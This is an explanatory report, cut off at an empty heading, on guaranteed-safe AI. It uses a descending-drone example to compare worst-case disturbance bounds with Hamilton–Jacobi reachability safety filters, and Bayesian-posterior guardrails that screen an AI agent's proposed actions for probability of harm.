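# Bounded disturbances and probabilistic world models as foundations for guaranteed-safe AI

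## What a safety guarantee about a model claims

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim to give an AI system a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour, typically an upper bound on the probability that it causes some specified harm. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which describes the parts such a guarantee needs, surveys ways to build each of them, and argues that the main alternatives are inadequate for highly autonomous systems and for systems in safety-critical settings.

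The alternatives they had in mind are mostly forms of testing. Dalrymple (2024) gave the complaint in more detail in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency). An evaluation puts a finite list of questions to a model. Finding a problem tells the evaluators something definite, but a clean result is weak evidence about how the model will respond to other prompts, or how it will behave when users build it into larger programs that call it repeatedly. Skilled people who try to provoke bad outputs face the same limit, since they cannot try everything. Dalrymple wanted a probabilistic guarantee that covers an infinite family of plausible deployment conditions. A proof can cover such a family, which no test suite can run through case by case, provided that somebody has first described the family mathematically.

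That description is the first of three parts that Dalrymple and colleagues require. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions may affect the world. A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

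A safety guarantee needs a world model because physical harm happens outside the AI system. Some useful properties can be defined from a system's inputs and outputs alone. An image classifier is robust, for instance, if small changes to a picture never change its label. But "the tank does not overflow" has no meaning until someone has written down how the tank, the valve and the water behave. Specifications can also be subtler. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme thesis (May 2026), gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm compared with what would have happened had the system done nothing.

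Verifiers also vary in strength. The strictest produce sound bounds, meaning the true probability of failure within the model cannot exceed the stated figure. Dalrymple later widened his programme to admit estimates that are correct only in the limit of increasing computation, if their training includes an adversary searching for errors. Either way, finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one, so a powerful but untrusted AI system can search for the proof and a small, trusted program can check it.

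The guarantee is conditional. If what happens in the world is among the things the world model allows, then the system meets its specification, or fails to with at most a given probability. The verifier proves that this conclusion follows from the model, but doesn't check that the model matches the world. If the model is wrong, an accident can still happen even though the proof is correct.

### Over-approximation

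Dalrymple and colleagues address the first half in the third condition of their Definition 3.1. The world model must cover all future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them conservatively.

Over-approximation allows a safety proof about a coarse model to carry over to the real system. Suppose that a valve on a filling tank takes 2, 3 or 5 seconds to close, depending on how cold it is, and that water runs in at 10 litres per second until it shuts. An engineer who does not know those three figures assumes in a model that the valve takes between 1 and 6 seconds. This model allows every outcome the real valve can produce, and many it cannot, such as a closure that takes 6 seconds. In the model, at most 60 litres enter after the command to close. If the engineer proves from this that a tank with 60 litres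 to spare will not overflow, the conclusion also holds for the real valve, because the proof covers all of its closing times. A tank with 50 litres to spare would also be safe, since the real valve always closes within 5 seconds, but the engineer cannot prove this from the coarse model.

Making the range too narrow is a worse error. A model with closing times from 2 to 4 seconds will match the valve on most days, and it supports an equally rigorous proof that 40 litres of room are enough, but on a cold day 50 litres come in.

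ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals, calls the relation between the real valve and the 1-to-6-second model "behavioural containment", and lists it among the things that a language for world models should let people state and verify. From here on, this report uses *containment* for the related assumption about the world, that the true dynamics lie inside the set of possibilities used in the proof. ARIA also lists a looser relation, in which one model's behaviour stays within a known distance of another's. An engineer can turn the looser relation into containment by widening the model by that distance on every side. This still requires an assumption, because the distance is a bound that someone has to justify.

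How much justification to expect for a world model depends on where the model came from, and Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish six levels. At level 0, developers write no explicit world model, and their assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a learned black-box simulator. Level 2 is a learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that human scientists have proposed. At level 3, domain experts fully audit the causal model, or the distribution over causal models. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws. Level 5 again has no explicit world model, because the specification is strong enough to ensure safety in every possible world. The levels rank models mainly by where they came from and leave fairly open what form the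 model's uncertainty should take, so a level 3 model could be a single causal model or a distribution over several.

### A drone in a downdraft

The rest of the argument uses an example with easy arithmetic in which the form of the uncertainty matters. A drone descends at 4 m/s and must not hit the ground. In still air it can brake at 4 m/s².

With no wind, full braking slows the drone at 4 m/s², so it stops from 4 m/s in one second. Its stopping distance is its speed squared over twice its deceleration, or 4²/(2×4) = 2 m. A supervisor that orders full braking at a height of 2 m or more therefore keeps the drone from hitting the ground. This is a small but complete safety proof. The equations of motion are the world model, "the height never falls below zero" is the specification, and the calculation serves as the verifier.

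If a downdraft reduces the drone's braking by *d* m/s², full braking slows the drone at 4 − *d* m/s². Control engineers call a quantity like *d* a *disturbance*, meaning an input to the dynamics that the controller does not choose. A battery weaker than its data sheet specifies would also reduce the braking, so *d* can also stand for whatever the engineers have got wrong about the drone. If *d* stays constant during the descent, the stopping distance becomes 16/(2(4 − *d*)), or 8/(4 − *d*) metres.

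This grows without limit as *d* approaches 4. At *d* = 4 the drone cannot slow its descent, and above 4 it accelerates towards the ground even at full braking. So no height is safe against every conceivable downdraft, and a proof of safety requires an assumption about *d* in the world model.

Even a model derived rigorously from the laws of physics would need an assumption about the air over this particular landing site, because those laws permit violent downdrafts as well as gentle ones. Whether loosening the model is conservative depends on which part one loosens. Overestimating the wind makes the proof harder and the conclusion safer. Overestimating the drone's braking also enlarges the set of outcomes in the model, but it makes the proof easier, so it is not conservative.

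### Three ways to state what is unknown

One option is for the engineer to assume that *d* always stays within some set D, such as everything from zero to a stated maximum, without assigning probabilities to the values in it. D is then the *disturbance bound*, written D(*x*) if it depends on the drone's state *x*, for instance because the air is rougher near the ground. Computer scientists call this kind of uncertainty nondeterminism, and Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest it for human behaviour, where probabilities are hard to defend. The matching guarantee is absolute in form: the drone does not hit the ground, whatever values *d* takes within D.

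A second option is to use a single probability distribution. The engineer specifies how likely each value of *d* is, and the guarantee limits the probability of failure, for example by requiring a crash probability below 1%. The distribution can also cover doubt about the weather model itself. A *theory* is one complete probabilistic hypothesis about how the world produces observations. Suppose the engineer has two theories of the local wind and gives them weights of 90% and 10%. The planned descent ends in a crash 0.1% of the time under the first theory and 4% of the time under the second. The overall crash probability is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.49%, so the descent meets the 1% limit.

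Long records from the site may justify the engineer's 90%, but if a new tower went up beside it last week, there may be no good basis for the figure. The second case is an example of *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which nobody has grounds to assign a single probability. The throw of a fair die is uncertain but not in Knight's sense, because everyone can agree that each face has a one in six chance.

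The third way to represent the uncertainty, meant for such cases, is a set of distributions. The standard version is a *credal set*, a closed, convex set of probability distributions that the engineer treats as admissible. Convex means that any weighted mixture of two members is also a member. The engineer puts both wind theories in the set without weighting them, so there is no average to take. The engineer instead compares the limit with the *upper probability* of a crash, which is the highest probability that any member of the set gives. Here it is 4%, the probability under the worse theory, because no mixture of the two can give a higher one. The same descent, with the same two theories, now fails the 1% limit.

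The third form includes the other two as extreme cases. A credal set with a single member is a distribution. A credal set that contains every distribution over D amounts to the bare set of values, because one of its members puts all the probability on the worst value of *d*. This is presumably why ARIA described credal sets as "an elegant baseline combination" of probability and nondeterminism. In its call, ARIA bluntly criticised the second form, saying that probability alone does not reflect enough humility about what modellers know, and that correctness should mean that the probability of harm stays under a socially agreed limit for *every* model in a class. Ammann takes the same position in the 2026 thesis, calling for a framework with room for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty and describing the step from probabilistic to imprecise-probabilistic models as an expansion of what people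 can verify.

The forms differ in what someone must assert, but the more cautious ones can still be false. A maximum for *d* can be too low, and the right distribution can lie outside a credal set that seems large enough, just as a single distribution can be wrong.

Who that someone is remains a practical question as well as a philosophical one. Dalrymple called the world model the "root of trust" for a system's certification, and concluded that teams of humans must audit it and that its language must be one they can read. AI systems may draft most of the model, supervised by experts in the field. Ammann similarly argues that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her thesis proposes tools to help auditors find hidden assumptions, and monitors that check, while the system runs, whether observations are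 consistent with the model.

ARIA's programme has moved towards problems that don't involve physical disturbances such as wind. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than he expected, and that the programme would broaden its mathematical toolkit instead of funding a dedicated machine-learning team. The current programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives the total backing as £59m and the focus of applications as cybersecurity. ARIA has dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical uses, which include drones, though earlier projects of that kind will finish as scheduled. Proofs about software also rest on assumptions, for example about compilers and chips, but these assumptions concern things that people designed and can inspect.

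An auditor can check the arithmetic in the drone's certificate in a minute. The equations of motion are standard mechanics, and a few flights on a calm day will show whether the drone really brakes at 4 m/s². But those flights provide no information about *d*, so the auditor still needs to know which statement about the downdraft a proof may rely on and who can vouch for it.

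## The case for treating model error as a bounded worst-case disturbance

Control engineers' standard answer to the auditor's question is that the proof may assume nothing about the downdraft except the disturbance bound D. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is a general tool for such proofs. It computes the states from which some controller can keep a system from failing under any disturbance within the bound. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) is a tutorial on the method. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) used it to supervise quadrotors, which are small four-rotor drones, while they learned to fly.

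### The game between controller and disturbance

The world model has the form

*x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*), with *d* in D(*x*).

Here *x* is the state of the system, *x*′ is its rate of change, *u* is the control and *d* is the disturbance. The engineers know the function *f*, and they put everything they don't know into *d*. The drone's state is its height *h* and its downward speed *v*. The height changes at the rate −*v* and the speed at the rate −*u* + *d*, where *u* is the braking the controller commands, from 0 to 4 m/s², and *d* is the braking lost to the downdraft. Below, "D = 1" means the set of all values of *d* from 0 to 1 m/s².

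The specification is written as a safety margin *l*(*x*), which is negative in any state that counts as a failure. The drone's margin is its height. Because the margin is a number rather than a yes-or-no verdict, engineers can check whether the system ever fails by solving an optimisation problem to find the smallest value the margin reaches.

The controller then plays a game against an imaginary opponent. At each moment, the controller picks *u* to keep the smallest margin as large as possible, and the opponent picks *d* from D(*x*) to make it as small as possible. The opponent chooses knowing the controller's current choice but not its future ones. As Bansal and colleagues explain, this doesn't require believing that the wind reacts to the drone, because a proof has to cover every way the wind could blow, including the one that happens to be worst for whatever the controller does.

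The *value* V(*x*, *t*) is the smallest margin reached over the next *t* seconds under the best control and the worst disturbance. For the drone descending at 4 m/s with D = 1, the worst disturbance is a steady downdraft of 1 m/s² and the best control is full braking, so the drone slows at 3 m/s². It drops 2.5 m in the first second and stops after 1.33 seconds, having dropped 2.67 m. Its value is *h* at *t* = 0, *h* − 2.5 at *t* = 1, and *h* − 2.67 for *t* ≥ 1.33.

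For most systems nobody can guess the best moves like this. Engineers instead compute V by starting from V(*x*, 0) = *l*(*x*) and lengthening the horizon by a short step δ at a time. The worst margin over the longer horizon is either the margin now or the worst margin from wherever the system finds itself after δ seconds, whichever is smaller:

V(*x*, *t* + δ) = min{ *l*(*x*), max over *u*, min over *d* of V(*x* + δ·*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*), *t*) }.

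As δ shrinks to zero, this recursion becomes the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality*:

0 = min{ *l*(*x*) − V, −∂V/∂*t* + H(*x*, ∇V) }, where H(*x*, ∇V) = max over *u*, min over *d* in D(*x*), of ∇V · *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*).

The gradient ∇V gives how fast V changes with each component of the state, so ∇V · *f* is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The Hamiltonian H is that rate when the controller picks the best *u* and the opponent then picks the worst *d*. ∂V/∂*t* is the rate at which V changes as the horizon lengthens. It is never positive, because a longer horizon can only leave the worst moment unchanged or make it worse.

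The smaller of the two terms in the braces is zero, so neither is negative. If *l*(*x*) − V is zero, the worst moment is now. If it is positive, the worst moment lies ahead, the second term must be zero, and lengthening the horizon changes V at the rate H. (In these formulas *t* is the time remaining. Fisac and colleagues use clock time and set V equal to *l* at the end of the game, so their equation has a plus sign in front of ∂V/∂*t*.) V often has kinks where its gradient does not exist, so mathematicians use a generalised solution called the viscosity solution, which is unique here.

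The drone lets us check the equation by hand. For a long horizon and a descending drone, V = *h* − *v*²/(2(4 − D)), the height minus the worst-case stopping distance. Its gradient is 1 in the height and −*v*/(4 − D) in the speed, so

∇V · *f* = −*v* + *v*(*u* − *d*)/(4 − D).

The best control is *u* = 4 and the worst disturbance is *d* = D. With these values the two terms cancel, so H is zero and V no longer changes with the horizon, so we can drop *t* and write V(*x*).

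### The safe set and the safety filter

The *safe set* is the set of states where V(*x*) ≥ 0. From any of these states, some control keeps the margin from ever going negative, whatever the disturbance *d* within D. Outside the safe set, some disturbance within D forces a failure even against the best control, although the drone may still be metres above the ground.

The same calculation yields the control to use, which is the *u* that attains the maximum in H. A *safety filter* can let any controller run while V(*x*) is positive and override it with this *u* when V(*x*) reaches zero. This keeps the system safe because the state moves continuously, so it can only leave the safe set by crossing the boundary, where the override stops V from falling.

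Many later filters replace this abrupt switch with a gentler rule. They apply the control closest to the requested one among those that keep V from falling too fast, so they start correcting before the system reaches the boundary.

Fisac and colleagues also proved that the bound need not be right everywhere. Pick any level α ≥ 0 and have the filter act when V falls to α. If the true disturbance stays within the bound at all the states where V equals α, the system never gets below that level. Suppose, for instance, that the air in the last half-metre above the landing site is far rougher than D = 1 allows, and that the bound is correct above it. A filter with α = 0.5 m brakes from 4 m/s at 3.17 m instead of 2.67 m, and the drone never enters the rough air. (It also never lands, so someone would need another procedure for touchdown.)

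### The drone under a fixed bound

The table gives the stopping height from 4 m/s under several bounds, and the fastest safe descent for a drone already at 2 m.

| D (m/s²) | Guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Height needed to stop from 4 m/s | Fastest safe descent at 2 m height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 m | 4 m/s |
| 1 | 3 | 2.67 m | 3.46 m/s |
| 2 | 2 | 4 m | 2.83 m/s |
| 3 | 1 | 8 m | 2 m/s |
| 4 | 0 | no finite height | 0 m/s |

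Assuming a larger disturbance bound D quickly raises the height the drone needs, which triples between D = 1 and D = 3. At D = 4, V falls by another 4 m for each extra second of horizon, so a drone 20 m up is guaranteed safe for the next five seconds but not indefinitely.

Now suppose the engineer assumes D = 1 and the downdraft is really 2 m/s². The drone needs 4 m to stop, but the filter doesn't apply full braking until the drone is 2.67 m above the ground. The drone then slows at 2 m/s² instead of the expected 3, and hits the ground at √(16 − 2 × 2 × 2.67), or about 2.3 m/s.

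The filter worked as designed. The proof shows that V cannot fall under full braking if *d* ≤ 1, but here V starts falling at 1.33 m/s as soon as the braking begins. An onboard monitor could detect this almost at once and flag the bound as wrong, but the drone would already be braking as hard as it can.

### Why engineers accept the worst case

The method requires no probabilities. An engineer who cannot say whether a downdraft of 0.9 m/s² is more likely than one of 0.2 m/s² can still assert that no downdraft exceeds 1 m/s².

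A worst-case proof doesn't require independence either, which is often the weakest assumption in a probability calculation. Suppose that in any given second the downdraft has a 10% chance of being at its maximum. The probability of three such seconds in a row is 0.1% if the seconds are independent, but close to 10% if a single weather front causes all three. The worst-case proof is the same in both cases because it already assumes the maximum throughout.

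A disturbance can also be the deliberate action of another agent. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, two aircraft must stay five miles apart, and the second aircraft's steering is the disturbance. The resulting safe set protects the first aircraft against a pilot who is trying to cause a collision, and therefore also against a careless one. Model errors can be treated as disturbances too. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, suggest treating friction higher than the simulator assumed as an extra force at the points of contact. They also object to the common machine learning approach of limiting the expected total penalty for unsafe behaviour over a whole run, because a dangerous moment can then average out against many harmless ones.

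For AI systems, perhaps the filter's greatest attraction is that it puts no conditions on the controller it supervises. Fisac and colleagues tested this by giving a quadrotor a learning controller whose parameters were all zero and releasing it in mid-air. The quadrotor began to fall, and the filter, which assumed disturbances of up to ±1.5 m/s², applied full thrust and brought it to a hover just above the floor. For a while the filter repeatedly overrode the learner's attempts to descend. After about 40 seconds the learner climbed towards its target, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the prescribed path, with the filter stepping in only during steep descents. The vehicle never crashed, but the overrides slowed the learning, because the learner could learn little from flight under the filter's control about what its own commands would have done.

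Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, put a filter in a full-size electric car and told a professional driver to try to leave the marked corridor. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, often reversing the steering near the edge, and the car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session. Both experiments are good evidence that a filter can restrain an unverified controller, but they took place in settings where engineers could write down the dynamics fairly well.

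Finally, the assumption is easy to find. An auditor who doubts the drone's certificate can ask for the evidence that *d* ≤ 1, and two experts who disagree about the wind can at least identify their point of disagreement. An auditor whose only objection is that D = 3 is too high can accept the certificate without determining the true maximum.

### Where designers get the bound

The simplest way to set the bound is to estimate it in advance. Fisac and colleagues placed their quadrotor on a scale, measured how the reading fell as the motors sped up, and fitted a one-line model of vertical thrust. To cover everything the model left out, they chose a margin of ±1.5 m/s² for one vehicle and ±2 m/s² for a lighter one that was more sensitive to wind, and applied it at every height and speed. Sahin and colleagues set a separate limit for each kind of error, such as up to 1 rad/s² for unmodelled turning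 forces, then multiplied all the limits by a number between 0 and 1 that they call a "robustness budget". They used 0.5 in simulations and 0.6 when an automatic controller raced the real car.

Component tolerances can supply part of D. To brake at 4 m/s², our drone's rotors must also cancel gravity, so they produce 13.8 m/s² of upward acceleration in total. If the manufacturer guarantees thrust only to within 5%, the drone may lose 0.69 m/s² of braking. Adding this to a downdraft of up to 1 m/s² gives D = 1.69 m/s² and a stopping height of about 3.5 m. The two errors add in full because, in the worst case, the motors are weak and the downdraft is strong at the same time.

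System identification, which fits a model to recorded behaviour, is a third source. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a method that looks for disturbance sets large enough for the model's predicted range of behaviour to enclose every recorded trajectory. When new data arrive, a single parameter controls how much the old data still count. At its highest setting, the new set must contain the old one; at lower settings, the model may stop covering old trajectories that no longer represent the system. The method gives only a probability that future trajectories will fall inside the predicted range, and this probability rises as data accumulate. Fisac and colleagues likewise learned some of their bounds from flight data as statistical confidence intervals. The evidence for D is therefore often probabilistic,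 even though the game contains no probabilities.

Whatever the source of the bound, designers face the trade-off in the table. A generous bound shrinks the safe set, possibly to nothing, and a tight one may not cover the true error. Fisac and colleagues showed how a bound that looks generous can fail. For the lighter quadrotor, ±2 m/s² amply covered the model's errors in ordinary flight. About 45 seconds into a test, they switched on a fan that blew at the vehicle from the side. The vehicle used part of its thrust to stay level and hold its position, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include. The effect grew near the floor. With only the filter to protect it, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly. In a second flight, they added a check that recent measurements were still consistent with the bound. The vehicle detected the mismatch, retreated upwards and stayed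 out of the disturbed region.

Presumably nobody had considered a sideways fan when choosing a margin for vertical force. A designer can add up the known sources of error generously and still miss one, and the total will not show that it is missing.

### Bounds that vary with the conditions

Solving the game for many bounds in advance can ease the trade-off. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) computes a family of value functions, indexed by quantities such as the size of the disturbance or the strength of the controls. When conditions change during operation, the system looks up the matching value function instead of solving the game again. The drone could use D = 1 on a calm morning and D = 3 in the afternoon.

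Someone still has to specify which member applies, and Sahin and colleagues measured what happens when that choice is wrong. They trained one neural network to give the value for any tyre grip from 0.4 to 2.0, then simulated a car with one grip while the filter assumed another. When the true grip was 0.92, errors of about 0.10 caused no violations. Assuming a grip 0.20 too high sent the car out of its corridor in 43% of trials, and an error of 0.30 did so in roughly 90%.

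Assuming too little grip was nearly as bad, with 40% of trials failing at an error of 0.20. Assuming low grip is not necessarily cautious, because a low-grip model's behaviours do not include those of a car with more grip. Sahin and colleagues explain that the filter intervened as though grip were scarce, and its commands could then take a car with more grip out of the corridor. Containment needs a set that includes the true value, which a single pessimistic guess may not provide. On the real car, the team tested only errors small enough to have caused no failures in simulation.

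A bound based on the latest measurement can also fail when the disturbance varies from place to place. Suppose the drone measures a downdraft of 1 m/s² at 10 m, looks up D = 1 and plans to brake at 2.67 m. If the downdraft at 2.67 m is 2 m/s², the drone crashes as before. *From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) simulated this mistake with a drone flying among buildings where the wind strengthened towards the ground. A filter that switched between constant bounds according to the latest measurement failed in 48 of 50 runs. One that assumed the maximum wind everywhere never failed, but it was so cautious that the drone often stayed in its starting area.

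Their own method treats a disturbance that changes over space as one that grows over time along the drone's path. Offline, they compute value functions for disturbances that grow at various rates up to a known maximum. In flight, the drone estimates the wind and its rate of change, and the filter assumes that the wind will keep growing at the fastest recently observed rate. The version computed on a grid failed in 2% of runs and got much closer to its goals than the worst-case filter did. In five trials with a real drone, it never crashed, while the switching filter crashed in four out of five, though the experimenters simulated the wind by altering the position readings.

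The method's users must still know the maximum disturbance and a limit on how sharply it can change over distance. Both limits must hold across the whole area, though users no longer need a map of the wind. The drone must be able to estimate the wind as it flies. It also needs a refuge, such as the open air above the rooftops, where it can stay safe even in the strongest wind.

Faster hardware may make the precomputed family unnecessary. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) describes a GPU solver that recomputes the reachable set at the speed of a robot's control loop, so engineers don't have to fix the disturbance model before deployment. The most direct test would be a safety filter on a robot whose disturbances shift during a mission, which the paper leaves for future work. The solver cannot supply the disturbance bound, which it needs as input, but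 it can shorten the delay between learning a better bound and using it.

### What it costs to compute the value

The classical method stores V at every point of a grid over the state space. The drone has two state variables, and a grid with 50 points along each has 2,500 points. Each further variable multiplies this by 50. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) gives a figure of nearly 10¹⁷ points for a quadcopter model with ten variables. At the paper's estimate of a millisecond per point, the calculation would take about three million years.

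They avoided this by splitting the model into three parts, one with two variables and two with four each, which cut the computation to about three hours. Starting each update from the previous solution, and refining a coarse grid before moving to a fine one, cut an update to about two minutes. The split gives exact results only if the parts don't influence one another, or do so in a restricted way. It worked here because the model covers only flight close to a hover. A drone that tilts steeply needs a larger model, or a larger D to cover what the smaller model leaves out.

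Most systems cannot be split up so neatly. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used grid methods in practice on systems with at most six dimensions. Neural networks offer a way past this limit. One approach trains a network to satisfy the variational inequality at many sampled states, so the computation needed depends on how complicated V is rather than on the number of grid points. Another learns by playing the game, as when Li and colleagues train one network to control the system, another to disturb it, and a third to estimate the value of each state. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses a similar game for learned world models.

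These methods do scale, but the largest system in the survey's table of the main works, with a learned value function in 112 dimensions, assumed no disturbance. The largest with an adversarial disturbance has ten dimensions. Training against a learned opponent is also limited because that opponent may not be the worst one. Li and colleagues report no safety violations against the adversaries they trained, which is weaker than showing safety against every disturbance within the bound.

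A learned V is also only an approximation, and an error in V can cause an accident even when D is right. In simulations by Tonkens and colleagues, their method failed in 2% of runs with value functions computed on a grid and in 34% with a learned one. They attribute most of the difference to inaccuracies in the network, and many of the failures happened where there was hardly any wind.

So the approximation error needs its own bound. If the engineer can prove that the drone's learned value is never more than 0.3 m too high, the filter can act when the value falls to 0.3 m and keep its guarantee, although the drone will then brake 0.3 m higher. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) shows how to obtain such a proof. It proves a limit on how far the network departs from the Hamilton–Jacobi equation across the whole region of interest, including the states between training samples,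 and uses that limit to derive inner and outer approximations of the reachable set. Other researchers correct the learned set by testing it on samples, which gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Sahin and colleagues did neither for the network in their car, and they call its safe set uncertified.

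## The case for a Bayesian distribution over world models

A disturbance bound divides downdrafts into those the drone must survive and those it may ignore, without accounting for how likely each one is. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes weighting the possibilities by the evidence for them. Its guardrail keeps a posterior over theories and checks each action that an AI agent proposes, rejecting the action if any theory that is still plausible gives too high a probability of harm.

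Bengio and colleagues introduce the idea with a committee of wise people, each holding a theory of the world that fits the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee could average its members' estimates of the danger, but the average may be too low if the right member is in a worried minority. Acting on the highest estimate is always safe, because the right member's estimate cannot be higher. In practice some theories are less credible than others, so Bengio and colleagues weight each one by its posterior probability and look for a credible theory that predicts high danger.

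A posterior changes with every observation the drone makes, by a rule the engineer chose in advance, whereas a fixed bound changes only if an engineer revises it. The posterior also distinguishes remote possibilities from likely ones.

The distribution can also cover doubt about what counts as harm. In the reachability calculation, engineers had to choose the safety margin before they could solve the game. In the Bayesian approach, harm is a yes-or-no variable whose probability depends on the theory. If the instruction is "don't damage the cargo", any touchdown faster than 1 m/s might count as damage under one theory and only a broken parcel under another, and the guardrail can consider both. Developers therefore don't have to write down an exact safety constraint, but they do need a process that generates data about harm, whose design Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

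The method also doesn't need a list of state variables with known equations of motion, since a theory can base its predictions on the whole history of observations. The guardrail only has to evaluate one action in one situation, which is probably easier than certifying an AI system for every input it could receive.

### From a prior to a posterior

Suppose the drone is descending at 4 m/s and its controller proposes to keep descending and brake at a height of 4 m. The engineer has three theories of the wind and gives each a prior probability. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the morning's observations under that theory, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

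| Theory | Downdraft (m/s²) | Prior | Probability of the observations | Posterior | Height needed to stop | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 2 m | 0 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 2.67 m | 0 |
| Severe | 3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 8 m | 1 |

The average crash probability is 0.70 × 0 + 0.29 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. A guardrail that used this average with a limit of 2% would allow the descent.

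If the priors match how often each kind of wind occurs, about one such descent in a hundred will end in a crash over the long run, as the average predicts. But the site has only one kind of wind today, and if it is severe, an operator who sends down fifty drones in a row will lose all fifty. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the *true* theory, a probability that is either 0 or 1 for this descent.

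### The bound for independent data

The simplest result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. It also assumes that the engineer can list the theories (the list may be infinite), that no two theories are the same distribution, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero. A classical theorem by Joseph Doob then implies that the posterior probability of the true theory tends to 1 as data accumulate.

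The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the harm probability under that theory, and picks the theory with the largest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the harm probability under the chosen theory is at least as high as the true one. The proof takes one line. Write P(T) for the posterior of a theory T and *h*(T) for the harm probability under it, and let T* be the truth and C the chosen theory. Once the truth has the highest posterior,

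P(T*) · *h*(C) ≥ P(C) · *h*(C) ≥ P(T*) · *h*(T*).

The first inequality holds because P(T*) is at least P(C), and the second because C has the largest product. Dividing by P(T*) gives *h*(C) ≥ *h*(T*).

For the drone, the products are 0, 0 and 0.01, so the guardrail picks the severe theory and rejects the descent. A small change to the calm theory would reverse this result. If it also allowed a 2% chance of a crash from some other cause, its product would be 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014, and the guardrail would pick it instead. The estimated danger would drop from 1 to 0.02, even if the wind were severe. The theorem would still hold, because it applies only once there is enough data, but it doesn't give the engineer a way to tell when that is.

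How long it takes depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. Suppose each wind reading equals the true downdraft plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3 m/s². If the wind is severe, each reading adds an average of 0.5 to the logarithm of the ratio of the severe posterior to the calm one, and 0.22 to the logarithm of the ratio of severe to moderate. These averages are the *relative entropies* between the theories, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts data from another. Starting from the priors in the table, the severe theory becomes as probable as each of the other two after about five readings on average, though an unlucky run of readings could make this take much longer.

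### Dropping the independence assumption

Successive wind readings are rarely independent, and an agent's actions also affect what it observes. In their second set of results, Bengio and colleagues let each theory be a distribution over entire sequences of observations, so each observation can depend in any way on earlier ones.

The posterior on the truth may then never approach 1. Two theories can make the same predictions about everything the drone will see above 4 m and differ only below that height, so no reading from higher up can separate them. But the posterior on the truth is also unlikely to fall far below its prior. For any tolerated failure probability δ, such as 0.05, the probability is at least 1 − δ that this posterior never falls below δ times its prior, however long the drone flies.

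Observations that count heavily against the true theory must be rare, because the true theory determines how often they occur. Suppose the severe theory is true, with a prior of 0.1, and has a single rival with a prior of 0.9. In a given minute, a gust alarm goes off with probability 0.5 under the severe theory and 0.1 under the rival. The posterior on the severe theory rises to 0.36 if the alarm sounds and falls to 0.058 if it doesn't. The reciprocal of the severe theory's probability therefore starts at 10 and moves to either 2.8 or 17.2. Since the severe theory is true, each outcome has a 50% chance, so the expected reciprocal is (2.8 + 17.2)/2 = 10, its starting value.

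This is no coincidence. Let *p* be the current posterior on the truth, *q*(*z*) the probability of the next observation *z* under the true theory, and *m*(*z*) its probability averaged over all the theories. By Bayes' rule the new reciprocal is *m*(*z*)/(*p* · *q*(*z*)), so its expected value is

Σ *q*(*z*) · *m*(*z*)/(*p* · *q*(*z*)) = (1/*p*) · Σ *m*(*z*) = 1/*p*,

where the sums run over all possible observations. The *q*(*z*) cancels, and the averaged probabilities sum to one. (If some observations are impossible under the true theory, the expected value can be smaller than 1/*p*, but never larger.) Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value a *supermartingale*.

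Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal of the posterior to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Suppose an investor buys the stock at 10 and waits to sell until it reaches 200. If it reached 200 more than 5% of the time, the investor would receive more than 0.05 × 200 = 10 on average and could expect a profit. So a reciprocal that starts at 10 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 200, which corresponds to a posterior of 0.005.

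They also show that this guarantee is about as good as it can be. Suppose a particular first observation has probability δ under the true theory and probability 1 under its only rival, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the posterior on the true theory falls to roughly δ times its prior (if that prior was small), and no later observation can restore it.

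### The cautious set

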